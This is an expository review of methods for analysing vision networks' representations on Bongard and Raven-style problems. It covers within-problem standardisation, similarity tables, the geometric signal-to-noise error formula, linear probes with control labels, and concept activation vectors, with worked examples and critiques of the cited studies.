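The most obvious choice is which layer to measure. In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) trained networks on rows of three pictures that follow a rule, such as "the number of figures goes up by one". At each layer, they checked whether rows with the same rule were closer together than rows with different rules. In raw pixels, this check failed in 47.5% of cases, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. The error fell over the layers in all four networks they tested, though for different reasons. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the distance between the average positions of the rules, relative to the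 spread within each rule, stayed about the same until the last layer, where it rose sharply. Measuring only a middle layer would have missed this rise.

The analyst also has to choose between one picture's vector, which suits a property such as size, and the difference between two pictures' vectors, which suits a change. In an ARC task, for example, the concept is the change from one grid to the next. Subtraction removes whatever the two pictures share, including the concept if both have it. One subtraction isn't enough for rules that involve three pictures, so Shang and colleagues used vectors that the networks compute from a whole row.

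Many encoders also give a separate vector for each patch of the picture. Averaging them is convenient but can hide small objects. If an encoder cuts a picture into 196 patches and a dot falls in one of them, that patch contributes about half a percent of the average. Other patches may carry some information about the dot, since the layers mix information between patches. One remedy is to average only the patches that cover the object. Minegishi and colleagues instead took the vector at the last position of each image in the model's input, where the model has already processed the rest of that image.

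### Standardising within a problem

The units of a network also differ in scale, and a few units with large values can dominate every distance. In *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems*, Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas (2023) corrected for this separately in each problem. They subtracted each unit's mean over the support images from its values, then divided by its standard deviation over the same images. They rescaled the query image with the same means and standard deviations. This step requires no training and doesn't use the support images' group labels.

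They tested it with three simple classifiers: the nearest-centroid classifier; the support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between the groups; and a classifier that takes a majority vote among the support images nearest to the query. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after standardising, with chance at 50%.

| Classifier | Bongard-LOGO | Bongard-HOI | Bongard's own problems |
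|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 67.1 → 73.0 | 68.9 → 71.1 | 57.5 → 57.8 |
| Support vector machine | 69.2 → 74.0 | 69.6 → 71.0 | 60.1 → 61.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4 → 74.2 | 63.4 → 69.4 | 56.8 → 58.1 |

The gains of 5 to 10 points that Raghuraman and colleagues emphasise are on Bongard-LOGO. The gains are smaller on the photographs of Bongard-HOI, and about a point or less on Bongard's original problems.

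A Bongard-HOI problem about reading a laptop shows why subtracting the problem's mean helps. The wrong pictures show people doing other things with a laptop, so all the pictures contain one. Suppose that one unit responds to laptops and another to reading, and that two pictures from opposite groups have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.98. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. This removes the laptop's contribution, which is the same in every picture. In a problem that contrasts laptops with books, the laptop unit would vary and matter a lot.

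A feature's relevance depends on the other images in the problem, and the distance between two pictures can vary between problems. An analyst may correctly find that the space is organised by the number of figures when pictures from many problems are pooled, but by the size of the figures within a problem where every picture contains two.

Some of the gain, though, comes from putting the units on a common scale rather than from the context. Raghuraman and colleagues also standardised the Bongard-HOI vectors with the mean and standard deviation of the whole training set, which are the same for every problem. This accounted for 1.2 of the 2.2 points gained by the nearest-centroid classifier and 2.4 of the 5.9 gained by nearest neighbours. The support vector machine did slightly better with the training-set statistics than with each problem's own.

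Standardising within a problem also makes distances harder to interpret. Twelve pictures give only a rough estimate of a unit's standard deviation, and a unit that hardly responds ends up with the same spread as one that tracks size. If its small fluctuations are noise, standardising magnifies them. It therefore makes sense to report distances both with and without standardising.

### One picture, several descriptions

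Linhares argued that Bongard's problems can't all be solved by a system with a separate perception module that describes one picture at a time and passes each description to the part that searches for the rule. The module has no access to the other pictures, so it must give the same description whenever the same picture appears. But Bongard's problems require different descriptions of the same drawing. In problem 85, a straight line remains one line where another crosses it, while in problem 87 the crossing splits it into separate segments. Linhares concluded that what a system perceives must depend on both the picture and its context.

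Standardised vectors depend on the context only in a limited way. The procedure changes how much each unit counts but not what it responds to, so it can help with problem 87 only if some units already respond to the segments between crossings. The tiny gains on Bongard's own problems are what we would expect if Linhares is right. A simpler explanation is that the encoder may have represented these unfamiliar pictures poorly, because it had trained only on Bongard-LOGO drawings.

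One could object that a vector of a thousand numbers has room for several descriptions at once. Linhares considered a version of this objection, in which a triangle remains one object but also has the property of "threeness". He answered that the same outline can also split into two objects, or into others, so the list of properties would have no natural end. This is a good argument against a fixed list of symbols, but it is weaker against a network, which needs to cover only the readings that occur in problems and may represent many of them weakly. Even so, distances in the raw space mix all of these readings together, and something still has to select the relevant ones for each problem.

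### Comparing tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis tests whether the chosen vectors are arranged according to a concept. It compares the table of similarities between the model's vectors with the table that a hypothesis predicts. Minegishi and colleagues apply the method layer by layer and credit it to a 2008 paper by Kriegeskorte and colleagues.

This example uses four pictures: one large figure (A), two large figures (B), one small figure (C) and two small figures (D). The model's table has six relevant similarities, one for each pair of pictures. If size organises the space, A should be similar to B, and C to D. If number organises it, A should be similar to C, and B to D. If the network measures only the amount of ink, pairs with a smaller difference in ink should be more similar. Assuming a large figure takes four units of ink and a small one takes one, A, B,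 C and D contain 4, 8, 1 and 2 units. The model's values in this example are invented.

| Pair | Model's similarity | Size | Number | Ink (minus the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| A and D | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| B and C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| B and D | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | −6 |
| C and D | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The analysis correlates the model's column with each of the others. The correlation is above 0.99 for ink, 0.51 for size and −0.26 for number. Size has a moderate correlation only because large figures use more ink. Without the ink result, an analyst might report that the network has learned size, because a score of 0.51 doesn't show that a better hypothesis exists. The method ranks only the hypotheses that someone has thought of, so the analysis should always include tables for obvious confounds.

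Four pictures are also too few to rule out chance. They can form two couples in only three ways, so one of the three possible tables has to fit best even if the similarities are random. Twelve pictures can form two groups of six in 462 ways, which makes a chance match much less likely. The usual significance test for a correlation doesn't apply directly, because each picture appears in several pairs, so the entries aren't independent.

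The method compares tables rather than axes, so the two spaces can have different numbers of units, and rotating a space doesn't change the result. One of the tables can also come from people's judgements of similarity. However, the method only shows whether a concept organises the space, not whether the network uses that concept.

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses similarity tables to show that context can change the vectors. The study gave a model 36 images of single objects, along with a question about either shape or colour. It averaged the vectors of the patches that covered the object, then compared every pair of images at each layer. Each property organised the vectors more strongly when the question was about it, but shape had the stronger effect under both questions. The model thus does a little of what Linhares asked for, with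 the question as the context. A similarity table for a vision-language model is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt.

### Forty rules, five held out

A similarity table shows whether pictures with the same concept tend to be close together, but not how often a solver that relies on those distances would make mistakes. Shang and colleagues connected the two in a simplified version of Raven's matrices. In each trial, the solver sees a sample row of three panels and two other rows, and must choose the one that follows the sample's rule. Each of the 40 rules applies one of ten relations, such as "constant", "increases by two" or the logical "or", to one of four attributes: shape, size, shade, and number or position.

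The researchers held out five rules at random and trained networks on the other 35, with 10,000 rows per rule, to name the rule that a row follows. They repeated this with 15 different choices of held-out rules. In the test, they used only rows that follow held-out rules and ignored the networks' own answers. They compared the vector of the sample row with the vectors of the two choices and counted the nearer choice as the answer. A network can do well on this test only if its space separates rules it never had to name.

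The comparison covers four architectures. ResNet-50 slides filters over all the panels at once, and the Vision Transformer relates patches by attention. The Wild Relation Network compares the panels in pairs. The Scattering Compositional Learner applies the same relation-detecting filters across all parts of its panel vectors, so what it learns about the "constant" relation for shape can carry over to size. All four beat chance on the held-out rules, and the Scattering Compositional Learner made the fewest errors. The other three had particular trouble with arithmetic rules. They learned these rules easily in training, but they poorly separated a held-out arithmetic rule, which applies the relation to a new attribute, from other rules.

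To compare the networks with people, Shang and colleagues recruited 25 participants online. After three practice trials with other rules, each participant answered 60 questions from a pool of 130, which covered 13 pairs of rules. The average error was 0.270 for the participants and 0.268 for the Scattering Compositional Learner on the same questions. Across the 13 pairs, the model's errors had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the human errors and 0.90 with the human response times. None of the other three networks had a significant positive correlation with either measure, and the Wild Relation Network's errors had a correlation of −0.67 with the human errors.

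The match between the averages is probably partly luck, since each has a standard error of about 0.04. The model also had 350,000 labeled training rows, while the participants relied on everyday experience. With 13 pairs, a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.9.

The human errors also fall into two separate sets. In nine pairs they range from 0.11 to 0.23, and in the other four from 0.43 to 0.51, which is close to guessing. The correct rule in all four hard pairs is a logical one. A predictor that only separated these four pairs from the other nine would reach a rank correlation of about 0.80. The correlation of 0.62 is therefore weak evidence that rules are difficult for the model and the participants for the same reasons. The response times are better evidence, because they differ even among pairs with similar errors. People took 18.6 seconds for one pair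 with an error of 0.20 and 6.1 seconds for another with an error of 0.23.

### The formula, term by term

Shang and colleagues then asked whether a few measurements of the space could account for these errors. They used a theory from Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*. The theory treats the vectors of all rows that follow a rule as a cloud, roughly the shape of a stretched ball in many dimensions. For a sample row that follows rule *a* and a wrong choice that follows rule *b*, it calculates a signal-to-noise ratio:

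$$\mathrm{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\|\Delta x_0\|^2 + R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1}{\sqrt{1/D_a + \|\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\|^2 + \|\Delta x_0\cdot U_b\|^2}}$$

The predicted error is the share of a normal distribution that lies above the mean by more than the ratio times the standard deviation. A ratio of 0 gives an error of 50%, 1 gives 16% and 2 gives 2.3%.

The numerator follows from average squared distances. Let *R*² be the average squared distance of a cloud's points from its centroid. The average squared distance between two random rows of rule *a* is then 2*R*ₐ². Between a row of rule *a* and a row of rule *b*, it is *R*ₐ² + *R*_b² plus the squared distance between the centroids. Subtracting the within-rule average from the between-rule average and dividing by *R*ₐ² gives the numerator. The factor of ½ appears because the denominator measures the random variation in half of this difference.

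The first term, ‖Δ*x*₀‖², is the signal. It is the squared distance between the centroids in units of *R*ₐ², so it grows if the centroids move apart or the cloud for rule *a* shrinks.

The bias, *R*_b²/*R*ₐ² − 1, is zero when the clouds have the same size. If cloud *b* is tighter, the bias is negative, because points in a tight cloud are on average closer to everything else than points in a diffuse one. This makes errors more common for one cloud than for the other. Suppose the signal is 0.4, *R*_b² is half of *R*ₐ², both clouds have a dimensionality of 25, and the overlap terms are zero. The ratio for rule *a* is then −0.25, so the error is 60%, worse than guessing. For rule *b*, the ratio is 4.5 and there are practically no errors. Sorscher and colleagues found such cases in a network trained on photographs. With one example of each flower, it recognised 87% of the pictures of prairie gentian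 when the alternative was plumbago, but only 44% of the pictures of plumbago.

*D*ₐ is the dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads out. If *Rᵢ* is the cloud's radius along direction *i*,

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i R_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i R_i^4}$$

A cloud that spreads equally in 25 directions has *D* = 25. One with squared radii of 9 and 1 in two directions has *D* = 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all of its spread is along one line. Higher dimensionality lowers the error because chance variations in distance average out over many dimensions, leaving most distances close to their typical value. In a low-dimensional cloud, a single example can happen to be very near or very far from the sample.

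The two remaining terms, the overlaps, measure how much each cloud spreads along the line between the centroids. Spread in this direction is the most harmful because it brings points of one rule closer to those of the other.

Suppose the clouds have equal radii, a dimensionality of 25 and no overlap. The denominator is then √(1/25) = 0.2. A signal of 0.2 gives a ratio of ½ × 0.2/0.2 = 0.5 and an error of about 31%. A signal of 0.4 gives a ratio of 1 and an error of about 16%. A signal of 0.8 gives a ratio of 2 and an error of about 2%. If overlaps add 0.12 under the square root, the denominator doubles to 0.4, and the error for a signal of 0.8 rises to about 16%.

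The 2025 paper prints the formula without the ½, which would double every ratio here. It also prints the overlap with *U*ₐ twice, although its text names both *U*ₐ and *U*_b. Sorscher and colleagues include the ½, and Kishida gets the same factor when reviewing the derivation in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*. Kishida also lists three smaller sources of noise that the short formula omits. They shrink as the number of examples grows, so they matter most in tasks like this one, with a single example per rule. Including them would make the error in the worked cases somewhat higher than the formula gives.

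At a signal of 0.8, the clouds are poorly separated. The distance between centroids is only 0.89 times the distance from a typical point to its own centroid. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters, would be about 0.15. Yet the nearer row is correct in about 98% of trials. Weak clusters can therefore allow almost perfect accuracy if the space has enough dimensions.

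### What the geometry explains

The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones in all four networks. Differences in signal accounted for most of why some types of relation were harder than others. In the Scattering Compositional Learner, for example, rules about constant or steadily changing attributes had the highest signal and the lowest error. Dimensionality and overlap showed no consistent pattern across types. In principle, the formula can predict which pairs of rules a solver will confuse, in which direction, and how often.

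However, the four quantities "predict" the errors only in a limited sense. The researchers calculated the quantities from the vectors of held-out rows, and the errors from distances between vectors of held-out rows. The agreement shows that a few numbers summarise the clouds well enough to recover the error rate, but it doesn't make it possible to forecast how a network will handle a new rule before seeing its vectors. It is also weak evidence of what the network itself uses, because choosing the nearest row was the researchers' rule, not the network's output.

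The formula also doesn't show what the axes mean, since every term depends only on distances and angles. More importantly, different properties of the pictures can produce the same geometry. In a row that follows "number increases by two", the later panels usually contain more ink, while "constant number" has no such trend. A network that responded only to the amount of ink would separate these two rules to some extent, and its signal could equal that of a network that counted, in which case the formula would give the same error for both.

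Newer work extends the geometry a little toward measuring the full space. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a theory with four quantities, one of which measures whether features such as shape and size lie along independent directions. A person still has to name the features before measuring them.

### Signal against dimensionality

According to the formula, a network should do best with a large signal and a high dimensionality. But Shang and colleagues found that as training went on and the signal for held-out rules rose, the dimensionality of the rules' clouds usually fell. The rank correlation between the two was −0.77 in the Scattering Compositional Learner, −0.41 in the Wild Relation Network, −0.37 in the Vision Transformer and only −0.12 in ResNet-50, where the standard error was just as large. Shang and colleagues call the effect strong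 and significant in every model, but successive stages of one training run are not independent observations, and the evidence for ResNet-50 looks weak.

Their explanation is that training compresses the representation. A network that has to tell 35 rules apart needs only about 35 directions for the task, and the vectors of the training rules did concentrate in about that many. If training pushes all rows into this small subspace, including rows with unfamiliar rules, the centroids may move apart while the clouds lose dimensions. The explanation is convincing for the Scattering Compositional Learner, where the share of the held-out clouds that lay in the subspace rose with the signal, with a correlation of 0.90. It is uncertain for the other architectures, where the correlation was 0.38 or less, and only 0.01 for ResNet-50.

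The number of directions in such a space may reflect the number of labels in the training task rather than the number of concepts in the pictures. Counting the main directions and then looking for one concept per direction could therefore be misleading.

A similar pattern occurs outside rule problems. Sorscher and colleagues found that in networks trained on photographs, dimensionality grows in the early layers, then shrinks in the last few as the signal rises. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) applied the same theory to brain scans in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*. They found that differences in classification accuracy between regions of human visual cortex came from the signal, whereas differences across most layers of artificial networks came from dimensionality.

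The trade-off also depends on the training objective. Shang and colleagues retrained their best network to maximise the signal-to-noise ratio directly. This gave the held-out clouds more dimensions than ordinary training did and kept the signal fairly high, but the error, 0.162, was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary training. A third objective, which pulls rows towards the centroid of their own rule, also produced high dimensionality but the lowest signal, and its error was 0.227. Two networks can therefore have similar error rates but differently arranged spaces.

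## Testing whether a named concept can be read from the space

Since distances alone do not identify a concept, a more direct approach is to choose one beforehand, such as number or convexity, and check whether a simple classifier, called a probe, can recover it from the vectors. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the space contains information about the concept or something that varies with it, though the network may not use that information.

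### Fitting a linear probe

To test for "two figures", an analyst collects pictures with two figures and pictures without, runs them all through the network and stores their vectors at one layer. A linear probe then gives each vector *x* a score,

$$s = w\cdot x + b$$

and answers "two figures" if the score is above zero. Here *w* contains one weight per unit, and *b* is an offset. Logistic regression, a common way to find them, turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 2 means 88%. It then adjusts the weights in small steps to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The network itself doesn't change. Finally, the analyst measures the probe's accuracy on new pictures, and often repeats the procedure at other layers to find where the concept becomes readable.

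The nearest-centroid classifier is also a linear probe, with the difference vector between the centroids as its weights.

### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

There are 462 ways to split a Bongard problem's twelve pictures into two groups of six, and only one follows the problem's rule. If the encoder gives each picture 1,024 numbers, a linear probe can fit any of these splits perfectly.

To see why, take any split and require a score of +1 for six pictures and −1 for the other six. This gives twelve equations, one per picture, with 1,025 unknowns (the 1,024 weights and the offset). The equations have a solution for every choice of targets as long as no picture's point lies in the flat surface through the others, which is true of practically any twelve different pictures.

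A probe that perfectly separates the two groups of problem 23 is no evidence that the network represents number, because a probe could separate pictures with odd file numbers from those with even ones just as well. Adding pictures makes the test more informative only slowly, because a linear probe can fit every possible labelling of 1,025 points in general position and half of all labellings of 2,050.

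### Testing on new pictures

A probe's accuracy on held-out pictures is much more informative than its accuracy on the pictures used to fit it. A probe fitted to random labels will get about half of the held-out pictures right. But a single Bongard problem has too few pictures for this test. With ten for fitting and two for testing, random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Repeating the test with all 36 ways of holding out one picture from each group uses the data better, but the results are not independent because the tests share pictures. It's better to generate more pictures of the same concept. With 400 held-out pictures, half from each group, the standard error at chance is 2.5 percentage points, so even 60% accuracy is clearly better than guessing.

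The held-out pictures must also differ from those used to fit the probe in ways that rule out simpler explanations. If pictures with two figures contain more ink in both sets, a probe that detects ink will pass the test. A stricter test would fit the probe on triangles and circles, try it on waves, and match the amount of ink across the groups.

### Control labels

A probe can also succeed on new pictures by memorising which kinds of picture have the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a check for this in research on language models. They gave each distinct word a random label and trained a probe of the same design to predict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

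$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}.$$

In a visual version, one could give each of Bongard-LOGO's 627 shape categories a random label, train a control probe to predict these labels, and test it on new drawings from the same categories. If a probe for convexity gets 90% right and the control probe gets 85%, the convexity probe may have memorised which categories are convex. If the control probe gets 55%, memorisation is a poor explanation. Giving each drawing its own random label would not work, because the labels of new drawings would be unpredictable and the control probe would always score at chance.

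A probe that detects the amount of ink instead of number could still be highly selective, because the amount of ink would not help it predict random category labels. The review therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the vectors encode the property.

A control can target such a confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where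 guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For Bongard problems, one could shuffle the number labels among pictures with the same amount of ink. A probe that detects only ink would then do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that predicted random word labels with 74.5% accuracy, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real labels. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that vectors contain no information about random labels. A vector that identifies a word also determines that word's random label, so low selectivity may reflect a detailed space rather than an overly powerful probe.

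### Keeping the probe simple

A probe with several layers can compute a concept that the network never computed. It could even learn to count figures from raw pixels, and its success would then show nothing about the network. This is the main reason to use linear probes and to compare the result with the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy.

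A linear probe can miss a concept that is present. Suppose a space has one unit for the size of each of two figures, with 1 for large and 0 for small. "Same size" then covers the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and "different size" covers (0, 1) and (1, 0). No straight line separates the two pairs, even though the two units together determine whether the sizes match. Many of Bongard's rules involve comparisons like this, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

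### Readable but unused

Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, used probes to find out why vision-language models fail at Bongard problems. In these models, an encoder turns the images into vectors, which are then passed to a language model. If the vectors separate the two groups of images, the failure must occur after the encoder.

Vompa and colleagues had eight models classify the query images in 500 problems from Bongard-OpenWorld and 800 from Bongard-HOI. Their probe, a nearest-centroid classifier, represented each picture by its average patch vector, scaled to length 1, and chose the class whose centroid had the highest cosine similarity to that vector. They call the probe's accuracy the linear separability ceiling.

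The name is misleading because models can exceed this ceiling, and a linear classifier could too. For instance, the same kind of classifier improved when Raghuraman and colleagues standardised the vectors within each problem.

The table gives results for OpenWorld in percent, with chance at 50%. People score 91.0%.

| Model | Model's answers | Probe on encoder vectors | Probe on last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
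| Phi, untuned | 59.0 | 84.0 | 76.4 |
| Phi, trained additions to the prompt | 94.2 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| Phi, trained weights | 92.2 | 84.4 | 74.8 |
| Phi, trained weights, contrastive loss | 95.6 | 84.4 | 93.8 |
| Pixtral 12B, reasoning first | 84.2 | 76.0 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 93.6 | 86.8 | 74.8 |

Phi 3.5 Vision, a model with 4.2 billion parameters, answered 59.0% of the problems correctly, while the probe on its image vectors reached 84.0%. The researchers then added a fixed instruction and 100 trainable vectors to the end of the prompt and trained only those vectors, on 500 other problems. Accuracy rose to 94.2%. The tuning could not alter the image vectors, because the encoder runs before the language model processes these additions. The image vectors therefore evidently already contained the information Phi needed for most of these problems, and the untuned model did not use it.

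How much the model failed to use depends on the prompt, though. The untuned model scored 59.0% when the images were placed within the instructions, but 79.4% when they all came at the end, which is not clearly worse than the probe. Rearranging the prompt was therefore enough to get more than half of the improvement from tuning.

The same trained additions helped less on Bongard-HOI, where the rules are about what people do with objects. They raised Phi from 52.1% to only 63.2%, below the probe's 71.9%. Training small adjustments to the weights raised it to 78.6%. Adjusting the encoder as well as the language model made no significant difference, which is further evidence that the encoder was not the bottleneck.

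The gap between probe and answers also depends on the prompt, although Vompa and colleagues call it pervasive. They tried eight prompts per model. With the best prompt for each, six of the eight models clearly beat the probe on OpenWorld, and only Phi and the smallest Gemma model fell short. On HOI, only Qwen2.5-VL 72B clearly beat it. Choosing the best of eight prompts slightly overstates the models' performance, but the gap looks much more robust for the relations in HOI than for the everyday concepts in OpenWorld.

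The probe succeeded on OpenWorld, where Haim and McNamee's nearest-centroid classifier reached only 58.2% with DINOv3. Much of the difference probably comes from Phi's encoder, which is a version of CLIP. CLIP learned from captions, and OpenWorld's concepts are largely things a caption would mention.

### Used but not readable

Qwen2.5-VL 72B shows the opposite pattern. It answered 93.6% of the OpenWorld problems correctly, while the probe got 86.8% from the encoder's vectors and only 74.8% from the last layer. With another prompt, the model again answered 93.6% correctly, but the last-layer probe's accuracy fell to 59.0%. The model evidently used information that this probe could not read. Unlike Qwen, Pixtral separates the groups better in its last layer than in its encoder.

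Vompa and colleagues attribute Qwen's success to nonlinear decision logic, but a simpler possibility is that each decision is linear, with different weights for each problem. The nearest-centroid classifier weights every unit equally in every problem, while the language model can compare all the pictures and give more weight to what matters for the rule. The probe also used only the image positions in the last layer. The model produces its answer at the end of the text, and the relevant image information may have already reached the text positions in earlier layers. Probing the middle layers and the position where the answer appears would help to distinguish these explanations.

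The rows for Phi show that last-layer readability and performance are only loosely connected. Ordinary training of the weights gave 92.2% accuracy, and adding a contrastive loss, which pulls the query's vector towards the centroid of its group, gave a similar 95.6%. However, the last-layer probe reached 93.8% with the contrastive loss, compared with 74.8% without it.

A probe can also score at chance because of a software problem. The last-layer probes on both Gemma models scored exactly 50.0% with every prompt, and Vompa and colleagues report that newer versions of the software fix this.

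### Probing relations between shapes

In *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, a course project at ETH Zurich, Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025) looked for geometric relations in Qwen3-VL-4B. They drew scenes of two to five coloured shapes, some connected by arrows, and asked the model seven kinds of multiple-choice question. Its accuracy was high for counting (96.7%), colour (96.8%) and finding a shape of a given colour (99.5%), but lower for shape alone (80.6%) and the relative position of two shapes (61.8%).

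The results for arrows seem paradoxical. The model correctly answered only 51.2% of questions about which objects were connected, although probes detected the connections fairly well at all layers. It correctly answered 92.1% of questions about an arrow's direction, although probes for direction stayed close to chance. This resembles the two patterns in Phi and Qwen2.5-VL 72B.

However, Geetha and colleagues trained the probes on attention maps rather than on the model's feature vectors. These maps record how strongly the model draws on each part of the input, and they were averaged over 32 attention heads and five processing steps. Such a map could show that the model attends to an arrow without showing which end has the arrowhead. If one head tracks the start of an arrow and another tracks its tip, averaging removes the difference between them. The failure of the direction probes is therefore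 weak evidence that the features don't encode direction.

The questions also differ in how much information they give the model. The direction question names both shapes and implies that an arrow connects them, while the connection question requires the model to find the right pair. The researchers also divided complex questions into simpler labels and averaged the results of separate probes. The probes therefore had an easier task than the model, so a good probe score paired with a poor answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to use information it had.

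### From a probe to a direction

A probe's weights also define a direction in the space, perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets of examples. This direction may be the best one for telling the pictures apart and still differ from the direction of the concept, which is the way a picture's position in the space shifts when the concept changes.

Suppose that unit 1 responds to both size and line thickness, and unit 2 only to thickness. A small thin shape has the vector (0, 0), a small thick one (3, 3), a large thin one (2, 0) and a large thick one (5, 3). The boundary with the widest margin classifies all four correctly by labeling a shape large if *x*₁ − *x*₂ exceeds 1. Its direction is (1, −1), but enlarging a shape adds (2, 0), which leaves unit 2 unchanged. Unit 2 has a weight only because subtracting it cancels the effect of thickness on unit 1.

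*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that signals unrelated to the concept, called distractors, can shift a fitted direction away from the concept's own direction.

Subtracting averages avoids the problem here. The large shapes average (3.5, 1.5) and the small ones (1.5, 1.5), so the difference is (2, 0), exactly the effect of enlargement. But this direction is a poor classifier, because a threshold halfway between the averages mislabels the large thin shape and the small thick one. Subtraction also depends on balanced examples. Without the large thin shape, the difference becomes (3.5, 1.5), which mixes size with thickness.

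### Testing with concept activation vectors

The best-known use of such directions comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), starts with examples of a concept, such as about 30 striped images from a search engine, and a set of random images. A linear classifier separates the two sets at a chosen layer, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept vector *v*. For each picture of a class, such as zebras, the method then calculates how the network's score *h* for that class would change if the picture's vector *a* moved slightly in the direction of *v*:

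$$S = \nabla h(a)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which *S* is positive. A score near 1 suggests that stripes raise the network's output for "zebra", and a score near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

Kim and colleagues warn that random images also produce a vector, so they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep only concepts whose average score differs significantly from 0.5. To check what a vector represents, they sort new images by their similarity to it. When they sorted striped images by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

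Later variants compute the vector differently. *ConEx* (2026) subtracts the average of the images without the concept from the average of those with it, and cites earlier work that found this more robust than a fitted classifier. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use no labelled images. Instead, they average CLIP's vectors for sentences that mention the concept, and fit a linear map between CLIP's space and the studied network's. This helps when a concept has few example pictures, but it assumes that CLIP's text vectors match the visual concept, which is less certain for "convex" than for "forest".

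### How reliable concept vectors are

A different draw of random images gives a different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild assumptions the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. The variance of the TCAV score often doesn't shrink in the same way. The score depends only on whether *S* is positive for each picture, and a value near zero can change sign however precise the vector is. They recommend using many random images and subtracting averages to get a stable vector, but doing several smaller runs to get a stable score.

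A stable vector can still have the wrong meaning. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a dataset of coloured, textured shapes. In one version, only triangles could be red, and the network had to recognise striped triangles. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and red received a high TCAV score even though the class depends only on stripes and shape.

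Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for red misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. But if red shapes in the test set were also always triangles, a network could have treated red as additional evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. Testing the network on pictures of red squares would show whether it does this. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that ordinary probes have the same weakness, because a concept's score includes the contribution of anything correlated with it.

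A concept's apparent effect on a class can also depend on the layer tested. Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept "cross" appeared to count for a class at one layer and against it at another, although classifiers could detect the shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. The vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the examples, so examples with stripes only on the right produce a vector for "stripes on the right".

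Finally, the result depends on which images are used as examples without the concept. In a test on skin lesions, classifiers that separated images showing a medical concept from random images were only 50–65% accurate. Replacing the random images with ones that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%. Bongard problems have an advantage because the opposite group lacks the concept and often resembles the first group in other respects.

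Good performance with a set of concept vectors does not validate the vectors. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines classifiers that receive only a picture's position along each concept vector. These classifiers did about as well with random vectors as with learned ones, provided that the number of vectors was similar.

### Accurate probes, poor concept vectors

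Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, compared ways of extracting vectors for six colours in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Their linear probes identified colours in new synthetic images with 99.6–100% accuracy. As an alternative to probes, they averaged the vectors of image patches that showed a colour and subtracted the overall average.

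They then replaced one colour's component with another's in the models' vectors for photographs, and counted how often each model reported the new colour. This happened in 84.7–95.7% of trials with the averaged vectors, but with the probes' directions it happened in 61.1% for InternVL and 3.7% for each of the other two models. A nearly perfect probe can therefore have a direction that hardly affects what the model reports.

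The comparison puts probes at some disadvantage because they were trained on crowded scenes, while the averages came from pictures of a single shape. The probe's design also affects the results. Savietto and colleagues' usual probe learned which patches to focus on. For combinations such as "red square" in Qwen, it was 99.9% accurate on new images, but substituting its directions never worked. A simpler probe that averaged all the patches was only 88.3% accurate, yet substituting its directions worked in 53.5% of trials. In the other two models, the simpler probe's directions rarely worked.

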